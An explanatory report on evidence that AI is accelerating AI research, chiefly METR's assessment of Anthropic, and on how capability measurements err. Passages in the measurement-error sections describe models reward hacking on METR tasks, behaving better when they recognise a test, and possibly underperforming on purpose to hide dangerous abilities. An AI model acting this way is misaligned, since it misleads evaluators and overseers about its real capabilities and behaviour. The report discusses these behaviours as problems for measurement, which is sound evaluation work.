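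There is direct evidence for parts of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast on average. Eleven months later, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. These figures depend on how inefficient the starting program is, Anthropic cautions, and don't carry over to real training.

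Zinner also describes an experiment in which researchers used better tools to train a better model. When a model with nine billion parameters failed a training task, they let it try again with modified prompts, tools and rules, and then trained it on the successful attempts. They tested it afterwards with its original tools. Its success rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks across several apps, rose from about 40% to 62%, compared with 53% after standard training. Because the model was so small, the result is weak evidence of how much the same method would improve a frontier model.

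*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, notes that some economic models predict that if AI came to do nearly all AI research, progress that would take many years at the current rate would happen within months.

### Code, research tasks and staff estimates

The share of code that AI writes is the weakest evidence of a speed-up. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its headline figure from an Anthropic securities filing. According to the filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was also more than 45 times the 2024 level. An earlier figure for Claude's share was 80%. If people wrote the same amount of code throughout, a rise from 80% to 90% would mean that total output had doubled, because their share had fallen from a fifth to a tenth. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it will soon stop rising however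 fast research goes.

Writing code is only part of research. If it takes half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous can at most double the researcher's speed. Thomas Kwa, of METR, points out that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase even the amount of code by only a limited factor. Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that its engineers were shipping 8 times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. So either AI was speeding up the rest of their work too, or they were writing code they wouldn't have written before.

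The second explanation is at least partly right. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that Mythos Preview made implementation almost effortless. Running those extra experiments is useful because some unlikely ideas succeed. But researchers presumably skipped the ideas they considered least promising, so ten times as many experiments should produce fewer than ten times as many discoveries.

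More code also creates work. According to Zinner, the number of code changes Anthropic merged each day rose from about 2,500 in May to over 30,000 in September, and copies of its code outgrew their disk and memory limits. A team of seven used Claude to help build a replacement system. Although code changes increased twelvefold in four months, nobody suggests that Anthropic's models were improving anywhere near twelve times as fast.

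The share of research that AI leads is a better measure because it covers more than code. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed tracking this share along with oversight of AI agents and use of computing power. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

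To get this figure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated it on Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). "Led" means AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the measured work was rated at least collaborative, and none was rated fully autonomous.

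Claude rated its own contribution, which is the obvious weakness of this measure. The rise from under 1% to 26% also depends on where the scale draws the line between collaborating and leading, because a modest improvement could move many tasks across that line at once. The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the AI-led tasks had once taken 26% of staff time and now took none, with everything else unchanged, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be higher, because AI also helps with most other tasks, or lower, because supervision takes time and the AI-led tasks may be the quick ones.

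Staff can estimate their speed-up directly, but people are poor judges of it. Tokenfeed, a site that comments on AI news, reports that 130 Anthropic employees estimated a fourfold boost and that the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October, staff using the most capable internal model estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. They voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

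METR had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and said its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Bigger samples and better wording would fix some of these problems, but even an accurate estimate of personal productivity would leave out the time finished code spends waiting for an experiment.

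A change in the slope of capability scores is the strongest of these kinds of evidence because it measures the result of the research, and so already accounts for bottlenecks, wasted code and misjudged productivity. But it doesn't show whether AI was the cause, since a new training method or more computing power would also steepen the slope.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to combine these kinds of evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR was invited to do the assessment by Anthropic while Anthropic was preparing to go public. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown appeared midway through the assessment.

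METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Its staff saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

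Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The team based its judgement on internal evidence as well as benchmarks.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's index, the AECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The wider range therefore better reflects how uncertain the estimate is.

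The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gave two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's benchmarks were becoming saturated.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's rate doubled from 1 to 2, for example, it would have reached 1.2 without AI. METR was much less certain of this than of the acceleration itself. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but it thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one of them thought hiring was the biggest factor.

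For now, AI speeds up AI research mostly by helping people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. But researchers reported "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence" that METR considered most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The redacted evidence may not settle the matter either,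 since METR wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations".

METR kept control of its conclusions and took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged a subtler pressure, that criticising a company's redactions could jeopardise its future access. These disclosures make deliberate bias less likely, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

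### Models the public has not seen

The case for a lasting acceleration is considerably weaker without unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in the rate afterwards. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, more importantly, extended the data beyond the jump. METR wrote that these models made "a permanent slope change look more plausible than a one-time jump". Anthropic's April 2026 estimate of a similar change had depended heavily on one model.

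In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. That slope would be about 25 points a year instead of 29. The two lines would differ by only about 4 points after a year, so even several more models might not show which line fits better.

dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public ones and scored within 1.7 points of them, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate. The public isn't always far behind, then. But a company may use a strong model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. METR dated such models by when most Anthropic employees got access, which is a better guide to their effect on research than a launch date.

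As progress accelerates, outsiders who judge the frontier by released models will also fall further behind, even if companies don't become more secretive. In the six weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its system card, Anthropic's models would have gained about 1.8 points at the old rate and 3.3 at the new one.

### What a doubled rate means

If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, one year now brings as much improvement as two years did before. On a measure that grows exponentially, such as METR's time horizon, this would mean that the doubling time had halved. METR's range of estimates has very different practical consequences:

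| Estimate of the new rate | Progress in one year, in months at the old rate | Time to reach a level once two years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest alternative) | 13 months | 22 months |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 17 months | 17 months |
| 1.9 times (main analysis) | 23 months | 13 months |
| 2.9 times (highest alternative) | 35 months | 8 months |

The figures in the table are based on the new rate staying constant. At the main estimate, a developer whose safeguards take a year to build has to start when its models are about 29 points below the danger level, instead of 15. If the rate keeps rising, the developer will have to start when its models are even further below that level.

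Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the rate of progress has doubled, researchers must have become far more than twice as productive. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better algorithms. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units while training compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, so algorithmic progress must triple. If algorithms had previously contributed twice as much as compute, algorithmic progress would have to rise 2.5-fold. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for this increase.

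Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. Making progress 2 to 3 times faster then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares the result to a researcher who experiences ten days for every day that passes outside. This is more useful than having ten colleagues because large teams lose time to coordination.

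Cotra finds it striking that her tenfold estimate is so close to the 12-fold speed-up in the Slack polls. The match is only weak confirmation, since the polls are informal and her estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If AI caused much less than 80% of the acceleration, or if Anthropic also increased its computing power for experiments, a much smaller speed-up of researchers would explain the acceleration. The calculation explains how individual researchers can work much faster while overall progress speeds up much less.

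### Disputes over the size, cause and future of the speed-up

Some readers saw the assessment as evidence that recursive self-improvement was close. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put it less than a year away, and Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its own policy sets for accelerated research. By contrast, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic had described its research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

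These forecasts assume that each improvement in AI will speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A doubled rate of progress doesn't establish this, because a much better research tool that raised the pace once and then held it there would produce the same AECI data so far. METR found no clear sign of continuous acceleration in the AECI, though it said some of the redacted evidence made such acceleration more plausible. The public evidence that AI's effect on research is compounding is therefore much weaker than the evidence that progress has sped up.

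Brinsa thinks secrecy is the main problem, because models can help build their successors before outsiders know they exist. dprkay also thinks METR's graph frames the result strongly when the data would be clear without that framing. The complaint is fair for a number with so wide a range, but it is about presentation, and dprkay's own preferred fit still includes a substantial acceleration.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) offers the most interesting rival explanation, which is that Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. The thread dates from 2024 but includes a reply to METR's assessment. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's trend changed in much the same way in late 2025, with a roughly straight line before the break and another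 about twice as steep after it.

This would also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers. The comparison period began in March 2024, so it covers OpenAI's speed-up, which makes the earlier trend steeper. OpenAI also kept up its faster pace for at least a year while coding agents were much weaker, so a doubling can be sustained without AI doing the research. METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since then, and METR's best evidence on that is mostly redacted.

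Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, emphasises computing power for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which algorithmic progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

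where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is computing power for experiments. To make algorithms progress 2.5 times as fast with $C$ fixed, labour has to grow 5.3-fold. If $C$ grows in step with labour, both need to grow only 2.5-fold, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain in proportional terms. Some of that labour is new staff, so AI's share could easily be less than half, which is Tadepalli's conclusion.

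If AI made the extra computing power worth buying, though, how to divide the credit between them is partly an accounting choice. The distinction matters more for forecasts. Computing power costs money and takes time to install, so a feedback loop that needs more of it every round will run more slowly than one that needs only better software. A contribution from extra computing power would also weaken Davidson's argument against computing bottlenecks, because Anthropic may have avoided one by buying more machines. OpenAI has likewise reported both a record number of experiments per researcher in August and significant growth in its available computing power.

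Closer tuning to benchmarks could also make the AECI rise faster without an equal gain in real ability. The tuning would have to increase over time, because a constant bias would not change the slope. Outsiders would find such an increase hard to detect because Anthropic uses internal benchmarks. The best check would be a test that the company has never trained on.

Further data could separate some of these explanations. If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning models, its slope should stay near the new rate or fall as the easy gains from the method run out. If better models are steadily speeding up the research behind their successors, the slope should rise again even if computing power for experiments grows no faster than before. Testing this requires scores for unreleased models and figures for the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments, and outsiders don't routinely get either.

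## Sources of error in measured progress

Every trend described so far depends on tests that can overstate or understate a model's capabilities. For planning safeguards, whether an error stays the same or grows from one model to the next matters at least as much as its direction.

### Constant errors and growing errors

Suppose that the true time horizon grows as $h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$, where $d$ is the doubling time, and that every measurement comes out $k$ times too long. As with an unusually easy set of tasks, this moves METR's trend line up but leaves the doubling time unchanged. Models will still reach any given horizon later than the chart implies, by

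$$\text{delay} = d \cdot \log_2 k$$

If every measured time horizon is five times too long, models reach any threshold 2.3 doublings later than expected, because $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is about 8 months.

| Measured horizons are too long by | Doublings | Delay at a 3.6-month doubling time | Delay at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months |
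| 2 times | 1.0 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 5 times | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 50 times | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |

An error that inflates every measurement by the same factor matters less the faster models improve. If all measured time horizons were five times too long, developers would have eight more months to prepare. That would be valuable if a safeguard takes a year to build, but it wouldn't refute the claim that progress is fast.

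Measured time horizons also depend on the field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to fields such as self-driving and computer use, where the data were noisier. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, yet horizons across the fields appeared to grow at a similar rate. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, even a hundredfold gap amounts to only two years of progress.

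A measurement error that grows over time changes the slope of the measured trend. Suppose that the true time horizon doubles every six months and that METR measures the first model correctly, but the ratio of the measured horizon to the true one then grows by 20% every six months. The measured horizon grows 2.4-fold every six months, so it appears to double every 4.8 months. After two years the measured horizon is only about twice the true value, but extending the trend another two years would predict a horizon more than four times the true value.

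A systematic error of that size is easy to miss because random error can hide it. Lee reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20.

### Weak elicitation and small computing budgets

Poor tools, confusing instructions or a small computing budget can make a model fail at a task it could have done. If this weak elicitation holds every model back equally, it lowers their scores without changing the measured rate of progress. But a test set-up usually suits some models better than others, which can distort the measured rate too.

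METR could check this in January 2026, when it moved from Vivaria, testing software it had developed in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. METR compared five models on its original tasks in both systems:

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | +5% |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | −17% |
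| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | −7% |

The differences between Vivaria and Inspect go in both directions. When METR compared the scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and METR concluded that both models were somewhat sensitive to prompts and tools. On the enlarged task set, o3's time horizon was nearly the same in the two systems, at 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

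The choice between Vivaria and Inspect has a modest effect on the slope. Between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, the measured time horizon doubled 5.0 times in Vivaria and 5.5 times in Inspect, a difference of about a tenth. Most of that difference comes from GPT-4o, the oldest and weakest of the five models compared. METR's change of tasks the same month had a larger effect on the doubling time.

This comparison can't reveal weaknesses that the two systems share. If both give models the wrong tools or too little time, their results will agree and both will be too low.

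*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a token budget error that is unusual because an AI model made it. GPT-6 Astra, assigned to run a pilot experiment on other models, set the budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then treated those failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. If the missing answers were spread evenly across the problems, a model able to solve 80% of them would have scored 62%.

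A fixed budget can also make growth look slower if newer models would make better use of a larger one. This may affect AISI's cybersecurity horizons, which use a fixed token limit. Raising the budget with each generation has the opposite drawback, because part of the measured growth then comes from the larger budget rather than from better models. That part still matters for estimating what a well-funded attacker could do.

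### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

A model can also pass a test without doing what the tester wanted. A model asked to make a program run faster might alter the timer instead. Researchers call this reward hacking. In June 2025, METR reported "increasingly clear examples" of it on its own tasks, in which models tried to cheat to get impossibly high scores.

Undetected cheating makes models look more capable than they are. It is probably more common on long tasks, because there are more ways to cheat and more work for reviewers to read. Suppose a model legitimately completes 30% of 20-hour tasks and cheats undetected on a fifth of the rest. Its recorded success rate is 44%. With the slope of 0.6 used in the earlier examples, its horizon appears to be about 15 hours when it is actually about 7.5.

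Suppose cheating doubles a model's measured capability, which amounts to one extra doubling. If older models cheated just as successfully, the whole trend line is too high, but the doubling time is still correct. If only the newest model cheats, the line is too steep. Three real doublings would then look like four, and an apparent doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 4.8.

Testers can reduce these errors by fixing the tasks and monitoring the models. When METR revised its task set, it changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored. It also improved the automated monitors it uses to catch cheating, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026. But counting every detected cheat as a failure may understate what models can do, because some of those that cheated could have done the task honestly.

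Undetected cheating may now make measured progress look slower than it is, rather than faster. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If older models' scores include undetected cheating and newer models' scores don't, the trend line understates how quickly models have improved at completing tasks without cheating. But the reported fall in cheating is only as certain as the methods for detecting it, since a model that hides its cheating better would also appear to cheat less.

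Grading can be too lenient even when there is no cheating. METR's progress report links to a March 2026 note on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The note's title states that many solutions that pass the benchmark's tests would not be merged into the real project. A program can pass every test and still be too badly written to maintain. Counting such solutions as successes raises measured capability, but it raises the measured rate of progress only if their share is growing.

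### Training on the test

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test's questions or answers. It makes the model look more capable than it is, and it tends to get worse over time. A model trained in 2023 can't have had a test published in 2024 in its training data, but any model trained after publication might have. Contamination of an old public benchmark can therefore make progress look faster than it is, even if no one intends it.

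Mistakes in a benchmark's answers lower scores rather than raise them, and sometimes help to expose contamination. According to Lee, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, contain errors, so a model that hasn't memorised the wrong answers can't score much above 93%. A model that scored 97% would probably have memorised some. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, which gives no sign of this. The faulty questions do make strong models look slightly weaker, and they make progress look slower near the top of the scale.

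Outsiders often can't tell how good a benchmark is. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced that it had reviewed several benchmarks. It verified one and judged three to be flawed, but could not reach a verdict on four others because too little information about them had been published.

Tuning is harder to define than contamination. A company may train its model on exercises that resemble a benchmark without using the benchmark's questions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so a company could lengthen its model's horizon this way, perhaps inadvertently. One reply to the essay was that individual measurements may be easy to game, but six years of earlier results and similar trends in other data also support the exponential trend.

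Measurement error is a bigger problem for claims of recent acceleration than for the long trend. For example, leaving out METR's public tasks shortened the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by about 0.7 doublings. An error of that size in the newest model makes little difference to a trend measured over eight doublings, but it would account for over a third of the growth measured over two.

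Some tuning also produces real ability. A company that trains a model on thousands of security exercises gets a model that is better at breaking into computers. The model's score is a misleading measure of its general capability, but it may accurately reflect the danger the model poses.

### Test awareness

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR's progress report describes this as typical of current AI systems, and adds that they can and do choose to behave better when tested. This mainly affects tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it would deceive a user. It makes models look safer, rather than more or less capable.

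Capability scores understate what a model can do if it deliberately underperforms. METR thinks that capable models may do this, but gives no figure for how often it happens. If underperformance became more common as models improved, growth would look slower than it is. Better tools and larger budgets wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, because the model would still be holding back. The error might also be largest in the tests that matter most for safety, since a model has more reason to hide an ability to build weapons than an ability to do algebra.

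METR's possible remedies are at an early stage. It is considering highly realistic simulations, though it isn't sure they are feasible. It is also considering ways to detect from a model's internal activity or written reasoning that the model is thinking about being tested. METR may also look at how companies could track worrying behaviour in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test.

### Developers with and without AI

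Even an honest, well-elicited score on a clean test may not carry over to useful work. METR tried to measure usefulness directly in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and AI use was randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The trial tested early-2025 tools, so its result is now historical, but it is still a useful warning about scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, already had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's own tasks. A model could solve self-contained problems that would take a contractor about an hour, while AI tools slowed down people working on their own code, which they knew well.

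In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to AI's real effect.

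The main problem was that developers' reluctance to work without AI affected who joined the study and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can miss a large time saving from AI if developers choose which tasks to submit. In an invented example, a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without it and 2 with it. All ten tasks take 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will find no effect.

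Other problems made the results even harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. One developer never finished a task that had to be done without AI. METR thinks the raw figures are probably a lower bound and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

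Asking people directly avoids these problems but again relies on their perceptions, which can differ from measured results. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), participants estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, and their speed by 3. Looking back to March 2025, they estimated a 1.3-fold increase in value, although the trial that spring had measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the earlier gap between perception and measurement.

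### Models doing Epoch AI's work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported results on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the models' work by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% of the required points.

An AI that scores 65% may have earned the easy points, so it isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. The models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Every piece of work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had handed it in.

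*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models. None met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. The models' weaknesses were mostly in judgement. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which casts doubt on any plan to let models check themselves.

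A 17-point gap between models with nearly the same index value is a serious reason for caution about using the index to predict usefulness. But the set of tasks is small and comes from one research group that studies AI, whose work differs from most jobs.

A model's partial scores can also rise for a long time before the model saves anyone much work. Suppose a task has ten requirements, the work is acceptable only if all of them are met, and a model's success on each is independent of the others. A model with a 65% chance of meeting each requirement would produce acceptable work about 1% of the time. At 82% this rises to 14%, and at 97% to 74%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how steady improvement could look to an employer like stagnation and then like a sudden change.

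### Repeated tries and close variants

Benchmarks usually report how often a model is right on one try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are right every time. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model gets full credit for a family only if it answers every variant correctly on each of four tries.

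The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Under the stricter rule they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models did far worse, and one scored 80 percentage points lower when it had to be right every time than when it had to be right at least once in four tries.

The stricter rule gives full credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct, so some drop in scores is inevitable. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get full credit for only 61% of families. The leading models did much better than that, so their mistakes cluster in particular families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. Users could partly work around such weaknesses by learning where they are.

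The exam also overstates how often models fail at simple questions in general. A starting question qualified only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Comparing the scores for single and repeated tries is more informative than either score alone, because both use the same questions.

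A model's best attempt matters more than its consistency to an attacker who can keep retrying, and the best five models solved everything in the exam within four tries. Unreliability on this scale is therefore a better reason to doubt forecasts of rapid automation than to worry less about misuse.

### Exaggeration or a closing lag

There are two plausible explanations for why models do worse at real work than on benchmarks. Benchmarks may exaggerate what models can do, because developers train for clean tasks and testers choose tasks that a computer can mark. Alternatively, performance on real work may lag behind benchmark performance, with models closing the gap. Both explanations can be true of the current level of performance, so the disagreement is about how fast performance on real work is improving.

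*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from inside OpenAI, where agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). With the same slope of 0.6, 46% success at three hours implies a 50% horizon of about 2.5 hours. METR, by contrast, had already found its older task set too easy to give reliable estimates above 16 hours. It is therefore quite possible that measured horizons are overstated fivefold or more for this kind of work, although differences in the tasks explain part of the gap.

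OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sounds more optimistic. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes human direction, which may explain how the company could reach this goal even though agents working alone failed at more than half of much shorter tasks. OpenAI also found that its agents were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding more often.

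Epoch AI's experience is some evidence that the lag is closing. When one of its researchers tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task. By October, Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the evaluation and partly automated it. If the October and November rounds are comparable, the leading Claude model gained 17 points within weeks. On METR's judgement tasks, models have also moved closer to the standard its staff would accept.

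The evidence against it is that the leading OpenAI model didn't improve between the same two rounds and that Naam found slow growth in OpenAI's internal figures. With so few tasks and such short periods, neither pattern is strong evidence of a trend.

A lag can also persist without closing. Suppose that the 50% horizon is 15 hours on a benchmark and 3 hours on real work, and that the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months. After a year it will be about 150 hours. What happens to the lag depends on how fast the real-work horizon grows:

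| Doubling time on real work | Real-work horizon after a year | Benchmark horizon as a multiple of it | Lag behind the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 48 hours | 3 times | 6 months |
| 3.6 months | 30 hours | 5 times | 8 months |
| 7 months | 10 hours | 15 times | 14 months |

The lag starts at 8 months in every case. If it stays there, the benchmark misstates the level of capability but measures the rate of progress correctly, and planners can correct for the error with a fixed delay. If the lag grows to 14 months, the benchmark also exaggerates the rate of progress.

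Repeated measurement on real work could distinguish these cases within about a year. Graders would need to mark a fixed set of ordinary tasks by the same standard each time, preferably without knowing whether a person or a model had done the work. They would also need to retest older models with current tools, to avoid mistaking better elicitation for a better model, and add some new, private tasks each round to check for tuning.

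Evaluators should also keep the tasks that models have mastered. If they replace every solved task with a harder one, the score could stay flat for years while models take over more and more of the job. If Epoch AI had counted its chart task at 100% alongside eleven others averaging 65%, the average would have been 68%.

Such studies are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and it might be hard to find someone with the right skills who could spare a month. AI companies can collect much of this evidence more cheaply because their staff already use models for real work every day. Naam credits OpenAI with setting the standard for publishing it and wants Anthropic to release figures of the same quality.

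## Capability thresholds and safety margins

Developers have to choose safeguards before anyone finishes such studies of real work. Several leading companies do this with capability thresholds, levels of ability set in advance at which a developer's policy requires more safeguards or a new risk assessment. The developer picks a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. It acts when a model comes close to the dangerous level, because safeguards take time to build and tests can miss things. The safety margin is the gap between the test result that triggers action and the dangerous level.

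Anthropic (2026) describes such rules as conditional, or "if-then", commitments. They appeal partly because people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on them. Someone who expects such models next year wants the safeguards ready, and someone who expects them in twenty years loses little by promising safeguards that the company may not need for a long time.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to put the required safeguards in place before deploying it. How far is sufficient depends on how fast models improve.

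### How wide the margin has to be

Passing a test today is no guarantee about the next model, so the margin has to cover all the growth that can happen before the next test. If a measured ability doubles every $d$ months, then between tests $T$ months apart it grows by a factor of

$$2^{T/d}$$

The results for METR's original doubling time of about 7 months and for a more recent pace of 3.6 months are quite different:

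| Months between tests | Growth if the doubling time is 7 months | Growth if it is 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 | 3.3 times | 10 times |

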